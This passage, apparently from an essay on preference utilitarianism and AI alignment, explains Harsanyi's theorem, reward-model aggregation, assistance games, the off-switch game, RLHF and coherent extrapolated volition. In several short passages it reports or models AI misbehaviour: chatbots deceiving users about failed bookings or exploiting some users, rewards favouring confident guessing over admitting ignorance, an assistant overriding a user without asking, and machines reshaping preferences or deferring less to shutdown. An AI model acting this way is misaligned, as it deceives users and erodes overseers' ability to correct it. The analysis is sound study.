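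The baseline is also not always a good outcome. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is inadequate when addiction, violence or discrimination has shaped that development. A woman with adaptive preferences, who has learned not to want an education, might want one after a few months with an AI tutor. A strict cap would treat this as a violation. The proposal therefore leaves the baseline open and suggests choosing it according to context. For education, one possible standard is a human tutor. This is sensible, but the cap then relies on a judgement about what kind of influence is normal, which is much of what it was supposed to avoid.

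Where people can foresee the kind of change a system might cause, its builder could ask them to choose the baseline and the cap. Someone might let a language tutor change her tastes in books and films without limit, but forbid a news app to change her politics. To stop the app from persuading her to loosen that limit, the builder could make any change to it take effect only after a delay, as with Alice's ban on fast food. A longer delay would better protect her against an app that persuades her gradually, but it would also give her earlier values more power over her later ones. The people with the most to gain from changing may also be the least likely to allow it, since a woman who doesn't want an education has little reason to let a tutor make her want one.

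## Adding up the preferences of different people

Even if a machine knows exactly what each of the three flatmates prefers, and doesn't change those preferences, it still needs a rule for combining them to decide whether to plan a quiet Friday or a party. Preference utilitarians add the preferences up, but the flatmates could instead vote, or pick the evening that suits the least satisfied of them. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism while taking the adding for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, but Harsanyi gave an argument for the adding itself.

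### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, so each person has a utility scale, U.
2. The social ranking of gambles meets the same conditions, so it has a scale too, W.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the social ranking agrees, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it ranks higher. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

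It follows that W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where every weight w is positive. The theorem applies to a fixed group of people who agree about the probabilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, and much the same reasoning works for the flatmates. Suppose their landlord may buy Ana a desk, Ben a bicycle rack, both or neither, and each of them cares only about their own item. He could toss a coin and buy both items on heads and neither on tails. Or he could toss it and buy the desk on heads and the rack on tails. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a desk and Ben has an even chance of a rack, so neither minds which toss he uses. By the Pareto condition, the social ranking must be indifferent as well. If buying neither item has a social value of 0, this means that

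W(both) = W(desk) + W(rack)

Suppose Ana thinks a second-hand desk is as good as a 60% chance of a new one. The choice doesn't affect Ben, so the two options must again rank equally in the social ranking, and the second-hand desk has a social value of 0.6 × W(desk). Social value therefore rises in proportion to Ana's utility. Her weight is the social value of moving her from the bottom of her scale to the top while Ben stays where he is.

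Someone who cares about equality may reject the Pareto condition, because the toss for both items or neither never leaves one flatmate better off than the other. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise instead. If the desk and the rack have the same social value and the landlord can afford only one, the theorem implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving Ana the desk, though the coin toss seems fairer. A utilitarian can reply that Ben's utility is lower if he resents never having had a chance, but this doesn't answer the objection in cases where Ben doesn't mind.

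A real machine would also meet the premises only roughly, since its estimates contain errors. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the result is still close to a weighted sum when violations of the Pareto condition are small.

More seriously, the theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. A machine that gave Ben a thousand times Ana's weight would satisfy all three premises. Changing the units can make the weights look equal without changing how much each person counts, since doubling Ben's utilities has the same effect on the sum as doubling his weight. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that one can easily add a premise that everyone counts equally, though Harsanyi thought he didn't need it. But equal weights mean little until we know how many of Ben's units match one of Ana's. Harsanyi's argument from equal chances gives everyone the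 same weight, but it requires someone to compare being Ana with being Ben, so it assumes that such comparisons are possible.

### Whether the theorem is about welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The numbers in the theorem represent people's choices among gambles. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up amounts of welfare, and the theorem does not show that its numbers measure welfare.

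Suppose welfare comes in amounts, and Ana and Ben are both cautious about it. Each thinks 4 units for certain is as good as an even chance of 16 or nothing. The square root of welfare fits these preferences, since the square root of 4 is 2, which is halfway between the square roots of 0 and 16. With equal weights, the sum of their welfare levels and the sum of the square roots of those levels rank some outcomes differently.

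| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities from gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Weymark added that even the use of a sum is a matter of notation. If we replace each utility U with eᵁ and multiply the results, we get the same ranking, because eᵁ¹ × eᵁ² = eᵁ¹⁺ᵁ². The theorem determines the social ranking of the options, but we can write that ranking as a sum or as a product.

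Harsanyi thought the objection made no practical difference. He replied that if we should always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She compares welfare to the size of a cube. A cube "twice as big" could have twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She argues that talk of amounts of welfare was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise. However, she accepts that his theorem supports only a weighted sum.

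Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi more formally. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the welfare numbers must then match the utilities from gambles, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Someone who adds up the welfare in the table can't extend his ranking this way, so he has to give up one of the premises, perhaps by refusing a gamble that both Ana and Ben want. Greaves objects that the proof assumes a separate quantity of welfare, whose existence she doubts.

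The objection is weaker against preference utilitarianism than against classical utilitarianism. The gambles people accept are evidence of how strongly they want things, though Randell's mountaineers show that this evidence can mislead. A builder also needs only a ranking of the options, whatever we call the numbers behind it, but she has to choose the weights to get one.

### When people disagree about the facts

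Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what can go wrong when they don't, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. Let the owners be Ana and Ben. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana is 90% sure that it will be red and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green.

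Suppose the robot will give Ana the whole cake if it is red and Ben the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from sharing, so both prefer it. But Critch and Russell prove that if the robot maximises a sum with fixed weights, at least one owner will expect less than 27, whatever the weights are. With equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Ana's weight is more than two-thirds of the total, it always gives her the whole cake.

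Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) give the general rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A plan is Pareto optimal if it can't be improved for one owner without making it worse for another. To follow such a plan, the machine must use each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner, and must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine then observes. If all owners have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

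For example, suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.9 while Ben puts it at 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If they make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. If the second day is dry instead, their weights are equal again.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake with two goals, one for each owner. One owner believed that the machine's moves always succeeded, and the other believed that they failed 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successes in a row, which had shifted the ratio of their weights in the first owner's favour by a factor of 1.25⁸, or about 6. When moves could fail, the first move failed, and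 the first owner's weight fell permanently to zero because he had considered a failure impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the second owner, who lost out, still expected at each step. She remained optimistic until the machine turned, and then her expectations dropped sharply. The researchers worry that someone in her position would be tempted to stop cooperating.

The machine is carrying out the plan that both owners chose at the start, so this change in weights isn't time inconsistency. The loser's regret is like that of anyone who has lost a bet. If both owners understood the plan, it is hard to say that it wrongs either of them. Critch and Russell also hope that such plans would make rival countries more willing to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

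But the rule looks flawed as a way to add up the preferences of a whole population. The owners agree on the plan only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Whatever the colour, the plan produces a total utility of 30, while sharing would have produced 40. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have the final say on their own tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Most of the people a public machine serves would also never have agreed to a bet. A patient who believes a false rumour about a vaccine shouldn't have less say in how her hospital treats her.

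A machine could instead form its own view of the facts and use fixed weights. If it thought red and green equally likely, giving the whole cake to one owner depending on the cake's colour would be worth 15 to each of them, so it would share the cake. This overrules a plan that both owners prefer, and no method avoids every such conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) combines the Pareto condition with the requirement that society never rank one option at least as high as another unless at least one person does. A collective ranking can meet both conditions and respect everybody's preferences only if everyone shares a single set of probabilities. For a public service, it seems better to correct people's beliefs first, as with informed preferences, and then add up what they want.

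### Comparing one person with another

The weights depend on interpersonal comparisons. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't use and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He distinguishes comparing levels, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben, from comparing differences, such as whether Ana would gain more from the ticket. Helping the worst-off person requires comparing levels, but utilitarians only need to compare differences, because adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities raises the total for every outcome equally.

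Harsanyi argued that we can estimate such differences because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If we knew enough about Ben's genes, education and experiences, we could work out how much he would enjoy the concert. We will often be wrong, particularly about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Harsanyi doubted, however, that he could tell whether admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves.

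This is a good defence of ordinary judgements, but it doesn't give a machine a unit, because Ben's unit would stay arbitrary even if we could predict all his choices. To find one, we would have to agree on a measure, other than choice, of how strongly people want things. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by Ng, argues for the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. That may suit a hedonist, but the deep ecologist's wish that an unseen valley stay wild involves no noticeable increase in happiness. This unit would also give more weight to people who notice finer differences.

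The philosopher John Broome holds instead that calling Ana's benefit greater than Ben's is already an ethical judgement, namely that it would be better to give Ana hers. But the philosopher Jake Nebel prefers to think that there is some way to compare people independently of such judgements. If Broome is right, a machine can't discover the weights by studying people more closely, because somebody has to decide whose benefits matter more before there is anything to add.

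### Giving everyone the same range

A common compromise is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between three flats, and we somehow know their real strengths of preference.

| | Ana | Ben | Total | Ana rescaled | Ben rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat X | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
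| Flat Y | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flat Z | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Z has the highest original total because Ana cares a great deal and Ben hardly at all. Rescaling gives Ben's mild preferences the same range as Ana's strong ones, so Y wins. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result again. Suppose a damp fourth flat becomes available, which Ana rates at 5 and Ben at −8. Ben's other ratings now rescale to 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.8 for Z. The rescaled totals are 1 for X, 1.7 for Y and 1.8 for Z, so Z wins.

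With only two options, rescaling makes everyone who has a preference score one option 1 and the other 0. The sum then becomes a majority vote, and the flatmates would have their party. Rescaling therefore makes more sense as a way to give people an equal say than as a way to measure how much they care. A builder might still prefer it because it limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating.

It also limits Nozick's utility monster, an imagined creature that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else does. If the monster gains 1,000 units from each loaf of bread and a person gains 1, total utility is highest when the monster gets every loaf and everyone else starves. Nebel points out that Harsanyi's premises don't imply this by themselves, because they don't imply that utilities are unlimited. If the monster's utility could never rise by more than 1,000 units in total, a loss of 1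 unit each for 1,001 people would outweigh its gain.

Large numbers of creatures with small utilities can dominate a sum in the same way. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* accepts that this way of thinking makes a strong case for putting animal welfare before human welfare in the world as it is. Rescaling doesn't help, and may make the effect stronger by giving every animal the same range as a person. Rescaling does protect against a single utility monster, but it also means that someone whose worst option is torture would count no more than someone whose worst option is a dull film.

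### What pooled ratings add up

Most chatbot developers combine people's preferences without explicitly choosing weights, by training one reward model on many raters' comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what happens when those raters want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, usually including the rater's identity.

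The standard preference-learning method, which fits the Bradley-Terry model, provably ranks options by their Borda count if it has unlimited data and raters compare randomly chosen pairs. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 10. If everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But averaged over all users, A gives its supporters 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points and B gives its supporters 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B has the higher utilitarian sum. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have rich parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on users' ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant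 less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who can't afford college without it.

Random mistakes can correct the ranking, but not reliably. If users chose as the Boltzmann model predicts with α at 1, those who preferred A by 1 point would choose it 73% of the time. A would then win only 44% of all comparisons, and B would get the higher score. But if A's supporters preferred it by 3 points, A would win 57% of comparisons, although the sum would still favour B by 4 to 1.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the utilitarian sums from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The standard method does give the right order if differences between raters act like random noise spread equally across all the answers, but differences over the Pell Grant don't act that way.

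The winner under Borda count also depends on which other answers people compare. Suppose raters make no mistakes and developers add an answer C. A's supporters rank the answers A, B, C, and B's supporters rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and now wins. Raters who understand the method also have a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would be 50%, so A would win again.

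Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range signals that raters disagree. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard model trained on both sets of judgments preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13% but was about 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

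That works well when the low scores are warnings about harm. It is less clearly right for disagreements about taste or politics, where judging answers by their lowest scores could let any minority that is upset enough veto an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the danger would be especially great if the sum included malicious preferences.

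### Compromises by adding and by multiplying

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine asked whether people think adding utilities produces good compromises. They compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities. They treat the product as a contractualist rule, meaning one based on what people could agree to. Participants imagined three equally large groups and three proposals from a health department, for example to reduce the cost of a medical visit. One proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another might save each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

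Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw an area chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The area chart makes the sum easy to see, and the volume of each box in the three-dimensional chart shows the product.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's proposal when they disagreed | Chose the proposal both rules favoured when they agreed |
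|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

People favoured the product even when they saw the chart designed for the sum. Without charts, they often missed a proposal that both rules favoured, probably because the numbers alone were hard to follow. The product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group. How often the choice between the product and the sum matters depends on the data. They disagreed in about 15% of cases in one collection of moral dilemmas, but in about 1% or less in two other datasets.

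The result is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it may seem. Participants saw dollars and days, not utilities. As Moore and colleagues note, multiplying amounts of money ranks them the same way as adding their logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the last could therefore choose the same proposals. The question also asked for the "best compromise", which suggests that every group should get something. All the participants were adults in the US.

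One clear advantage of multiplying utilities instead of adding them is that a machine doesn't have to compare Ben's units with Ana's. For the flatmates, the quiet evening has a product of 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 and the party has 2 × 7 × 6 = 84. Doubling Ben's utilities reversed the ranking by sum, but it doubles both products, so the quiet evening still wins. Multiplying does require a zero point for each person, however. Adding 10 to both of Ana's utilities leaves the ranking by sum unchanged, but the products become 228 for the quiet evening and 504 for the party. In bargaining, zero usually stands for what each person gets if they fail to agree, which favours people who would do well without an agreement.

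Multiplying utilities also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a coin toss will give Ana 9 and Ben 1, or the reverse, and the alternative is 4 each for certain. Both prefer the toss because it gives each an expected utility of 5. A machine that multiplies final utilities rejects the toss, since 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 9 × 1 = 9, and so violates the Pareto condition. If it multiplies expected utilities instead, it accepts the toss, since 5 × 5 = 25 is more than 16. But it values the toss at 25 although either result is worth only 9, which violates the second premise. Someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself may not object to that second violation.

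### Learning each person's preferences separately

A chatbot can give different users different answers. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling ratings produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like carefully qualified ones, a model trained on the pooled ratings learns to be direct with everyone. A personalised model could be direct with some users and careful with others. This would be better for the minority and no worse for the majority, and no one would have to compare how much the two groups cared.

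Developers can personalise a model by describing a user's preferences in the text the model reads, by training a small add-on for each user, or by learning a numerical profile from past conversations. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a set of tests for personalisation. This is a good reason to stop treating disagreements about style as errors.

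Personalisation can't settle decisions that people have to share. The flatmates can't have both a party and a quiet evening in the same living room, and a town can't build a different sea wall for each resident. Even a private answer can affect others, for example if it helps a user harass a colleague. Gârbacea therefore proposes bounded personalisation, in which safety rules apply to everyone and the model adapts to each user within them. But people disagree about what those rules should be, so setting them still requires combining different people's preferences.

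She also acknowledges that personalised models could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their values or manipulate them. The chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users did so by telling users apart, which personalisation also requires. Adapting a model to one person also means choosing between what that person wanted last year and what they want tonight.

Personalisation might not help the students who need a Pell Grant either. A chatbot that had data on a student's family income could tell her about the grant, but one that learned only from her ratings might never get any sign that she needed it, because a student who has never heard of the grant can't ask for it.

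## Which flaws assistance games, RLHF and extrapolated volition inherit

Developers almost always choose a method for learning what people want, rather than explicitly instructing a machine to maximise total preference satisfaction. The method determines which preferences count, whose they are and what date they are from. Assistance games, RLHF and coherent extrapolated volition do this differently, so they inherit different flaws. Of the three, assistance games are closest to preference utilitarianism.

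### Russell's three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed that builders follow three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Russell intends these principles to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that this model fails outside artificial settings such as board games, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He uses "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences rank complete futures and gambles between them. Behaviour includes commands, requests, inaction and even the objects and institutions people have made.

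An assistance game turns the principles into mathematics. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person may act differently because the machine is there. If Ana slowly puts a cup away to show the machine where cups go, and the machine ignores her purpose, it might conclude that she likes tidying slowly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a machine should infer from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

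A machine that served only its owner could be dangerous to everyone else. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a new reader's summary of Russell's book, mentions an assistant that exploits loopholes to get its owner the horn of an endangered rhino. Russell proposes a machine that satisfies an average or weighted sum of everyone's preferences instead. That brings back the problem of choosing Harsanyi's weights, and Russell lists comparisons between people and the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open questions.

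### Why an uncertain machine asks

Suppose an assistant has found Ana a cheap, non-refundable week in Lisbon and thinks there is a 60% chance she would want it. The trip is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't.

| | She wants it (60%) | She doesn't (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 10 | 0 | 6 |

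Asking is worth 4 more than booking, because Ana stops the machine in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse this kind of choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where the machine can act, shut itself down, or leave the person free to switch it off. They show that if the machine is uncertain what the person wants and the person is fairly rational, the machine gains by leaving the off switch alone, so it doesn't need a separate rule of obedience.

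The gain shrinks as either condition weakens. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether a machine should defer depends on how confident it is that it would decide correctly and how confident it is that the person would. Let p be the probability that Ana wants the trip, with p at least a half, and let e be the probability that she gives the wrong answer. Booking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Asking is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e. So asking is better only if e < 1 − p, meaning that Ana is less likely to be wrong than the machine. When p is 0.6, asking is better if she errs less than 40% of the time, but when p is 0.95, she must err less than 5% of the time.

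Present bias raises e at certain moments. Suppose Alice's assistant is 80% sure that refusing her a burger is right by her own standards, and estimates that she chooses wrongly 30% of the time when she is hungry. If the stakes are as symmetrical as Ana's, the formula favors refusing without consulting her. A machine that models human weakness can therefore have less reason to defer than one that assumes people are rational.

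The machine can't assume that people are rational, though. Russell points out that a machine that did so would watch someone lose at chess and conclude that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so the 30% depends partly on the builder's assumptions.

### When a change of mind looks like a correction

The formula also implies that a machine that is sure of Ana's tastes has no reason to ask whether they have changed, because in the basic model they can't. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues extended assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025), but the person's goal is still drawn once, together with the initial state of the world, and only the machine's beliefs about it change. If the person does something surprising, the machine can only conclude that its earlier estimate was wrong or that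 she made a mistake.

Suppose Ana spends ten Fridays in a row at home, then comes to love parties and goes to one every week. The machine's model includes only two possibilities, that she prefers quiet evenings throughout or that she prefers parties throughout, and it assumes that she chooses what she prefers 80% of the time. The odds start even, and each quiet Friday multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), so after ten weeks they are about a million to one. Each party then divides them by 4, so they are even again after ten parties and favour parties only after the eleventh. At that point, the model's more probable explanation is that she preferred parties all along and that her quiet Fridays were mistakes.

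A builder can shorten the delay by allowing for changes in preference. If the machine assumes a 5% chance each week that Ana's taste has flipped, it puts the probability that she now prefers parties at 57% after the second party and 84% after the third. But it would reach the same estimates if Ana still wanted her sleep and had merely lapsed two or three times. Assuming fixed preferences also weakens Russell's defence of his principles. According to the reader's summary, he would accept a machine that served people's mistaken moral views, partly because its behaviour would improve as their ideas did. A machine that assumed their preferences were fixed would be slow to follow that improvement, and would mistake their new views for evidence of what they had always wanted.

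Russell himself lists changing preferences as an open problem. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. Defining preferences over complete futures helps with brief cravings, since someone comparing whole lives would probably reject Parfit's addictive drug. It doesn't help with the Russian nobleman, who could watch complete films of his two possible lives at 25, watch them again at 60, and reverse his ranking.

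Russell also finds it hard to explain how changing one's preferences can be rational, because the changed self is less likely to do what the present self wants. But forbidding change would be absurd, since babies aren't born with adult preferences.

Russell also warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which he compares to propaganda. The basic model excludes this by assuming a fixed reward function that no action can alter. According to the reader's summary, Russell's answer is that the machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences themselves rather than a proxy for them. This removes any reason to tamper with the evidence, for example by tricking Ana into pressing a button marked "satisfied", but not the reason to change what she wants. Once preferences can change, the machine's incentives depend on which version of her the objective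 uses, as the comparison of eight objectives showed.

### Letting preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies games in which the person's preference changes from round to round. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, based on that round's preference. The two have to develop something like a shared code, in which her actions indicate what she wants.

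The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed code would have earned over the same rounds. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best fixed code's reward, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the general version, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so playing sixteen times as long roughly halves the average shortfall per round. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

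The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. Ana may want quiet this week and a party next week, but nothing she or the assistant does can affect which she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if preferences depend on earlier rounds. Suppose Ana has three possible preferences but only two signals, and an adversary picks her preference each round after studying all the earlier rounds. In hindsight, a code for the two most frequent preferences would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time. But in every round the adversary can pick a preference that Ana and the assistant have at most a one-half chance of communicating correctly. On average, they therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that code would have, however long they play.

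This result is about a hostile environment, but an assistant that shaped Ana's tastes would break the same condition, so the guarantee would no longer apply. Judging each round by Ana's preference in that round would then be the same as using the real-time reward that led a machine to push conspiracy theories on Bob. The model also assumes the assistant observes the reward after every round, so in practice Ana would have to report accurately how well each evening suited her.

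### What RLHF ratings measure

RLHF uses preferences more modestly. Typically, a developer hires raters, gives them a written guideline and shows them two answers to somebody else's question. The guideline might tell them to prefer answers that are accurate, helpful and harmless, and explain what to do when these qualities conflict.

A rater who compares two chatbot explanations of a tax form may owe no tax and have no wish to read either. She is judging which explanation is better. Her rating can be modelled mathematically as a preference because it is a comparison, but she gains nothing when the chatbot later gives the answer she chose.

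RLHF is less vulnerable to several objections to preference utilitarianism. Parfit doubted that a stranger's cure could make his life go better just because he wanted it, but RLHF doesn't depend on any claim about what makes raters' lives go better. RLHF also makes malicious preferences easier to exclude, because developers can instruct raters to mark down an answer that helps a user harass a colleague, however strongly the user wants that help.

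Adding up ratings is also easier to justify when the raters apply the same standard. If three raters each identify the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Here pooling cancels out errors without anyone having to compare Ana's units with Ben's. But when the guideline leaves room for raters' own tastes and interests, as in the Pell Grant example, pooling again produces a Borda count instead of a utilitarian sum.

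Whoever writes the guideline decides for everyone which preferences count. Harsanyi wanted to avoid this kind of imposition. A company can at least publish its guideline, so that people can object to it.

Training on users' own ratings brings back more of the flaws, because a user who gives a thumbs up to an answer to her own question is much closer to saying what she wants than a hired rater is. Suppose Alice, who is hungry, asks a chatbot whether one burger really matters. She may reward the answer that tells her to go ahead, while a hired rater can calmly favour the one that mentions her plan to eat better.

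Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose. Other methods replace many of the human raters with a language model that applies written principles. This makes the standard easier to inspect and revise, but somebody still has to write the principles, and the model, like a human rater, can misjudge an answer.

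### Old ratings and pleasing answers

Ratings come from particular people at a particular time. Suppose raters favour long, thorough answers one year, but by the next most users want short ones. A model trained on the old ratings will keep giving long answers. Its training objective resembles U″, which counted everyone alive at one fixed date, except that it counts only the raters.

Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the model, so this lock-in is much easier to undo than a superintelligent machine's. But the new raters may have spent a year using the old model and come to like its style because they are used to it. Their ratings would then partly measure the model's influence on them. Relearning Bob's values every year had the same weakness.

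Training also rewards whatever the rater approves of, whether or not she would still approve if she knew more. Suppose a model can guess the answer to a hard question correctly 20% of the time. Raters give it 0.3 points for admitting that it doesn't know, 1 point for a confident answer that looks right, and nothing for an answer they can see is wrong. If they catch half of the wrong answers, guessing earns an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, twice as much as admitting ignorance. Admitting ignorance would earn more only if raters caught more than 87.5% of the wrong answers. The chatbot that told simulated users their failed bookings had succeeded had learned to exploit a similar gap.

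Asking people to rate answers later would help in some cases, since a traveller eventually finds out that she has no hotel room. But the delay also gives a model time to influence how people look back on its advice, which was the problem with judging everything by someone's final values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

RLHF relies on what people approve of now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful machine should instead do what humanity would want under better conditions. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's "volition" is for box B. The machine would extrapolate much further, estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed together. The proposal applies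 an informed-preference theory to all of humanity at once.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now. The machine then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's volitions without strong opposition. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

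The machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

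The proposal avoids some of the difficulty of adding up preferences by having the machine stay out of many decisions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says that a machine should prevent people from being killed for raw materials, which nearly everyone would want, but should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. It would presumably let the flatmates plan their own Fridays too. However, deciding whether Ben's opposition is strong enough to block something Ana wants still requires comparing his preferences with hers.

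Malice is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky hopes most people's hatred would fade as they learned more and became who they wish to be, but accepts that it might not. He considers the possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and refuses to design the system to prevent this because, in his view, programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world themselves. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the machine off.

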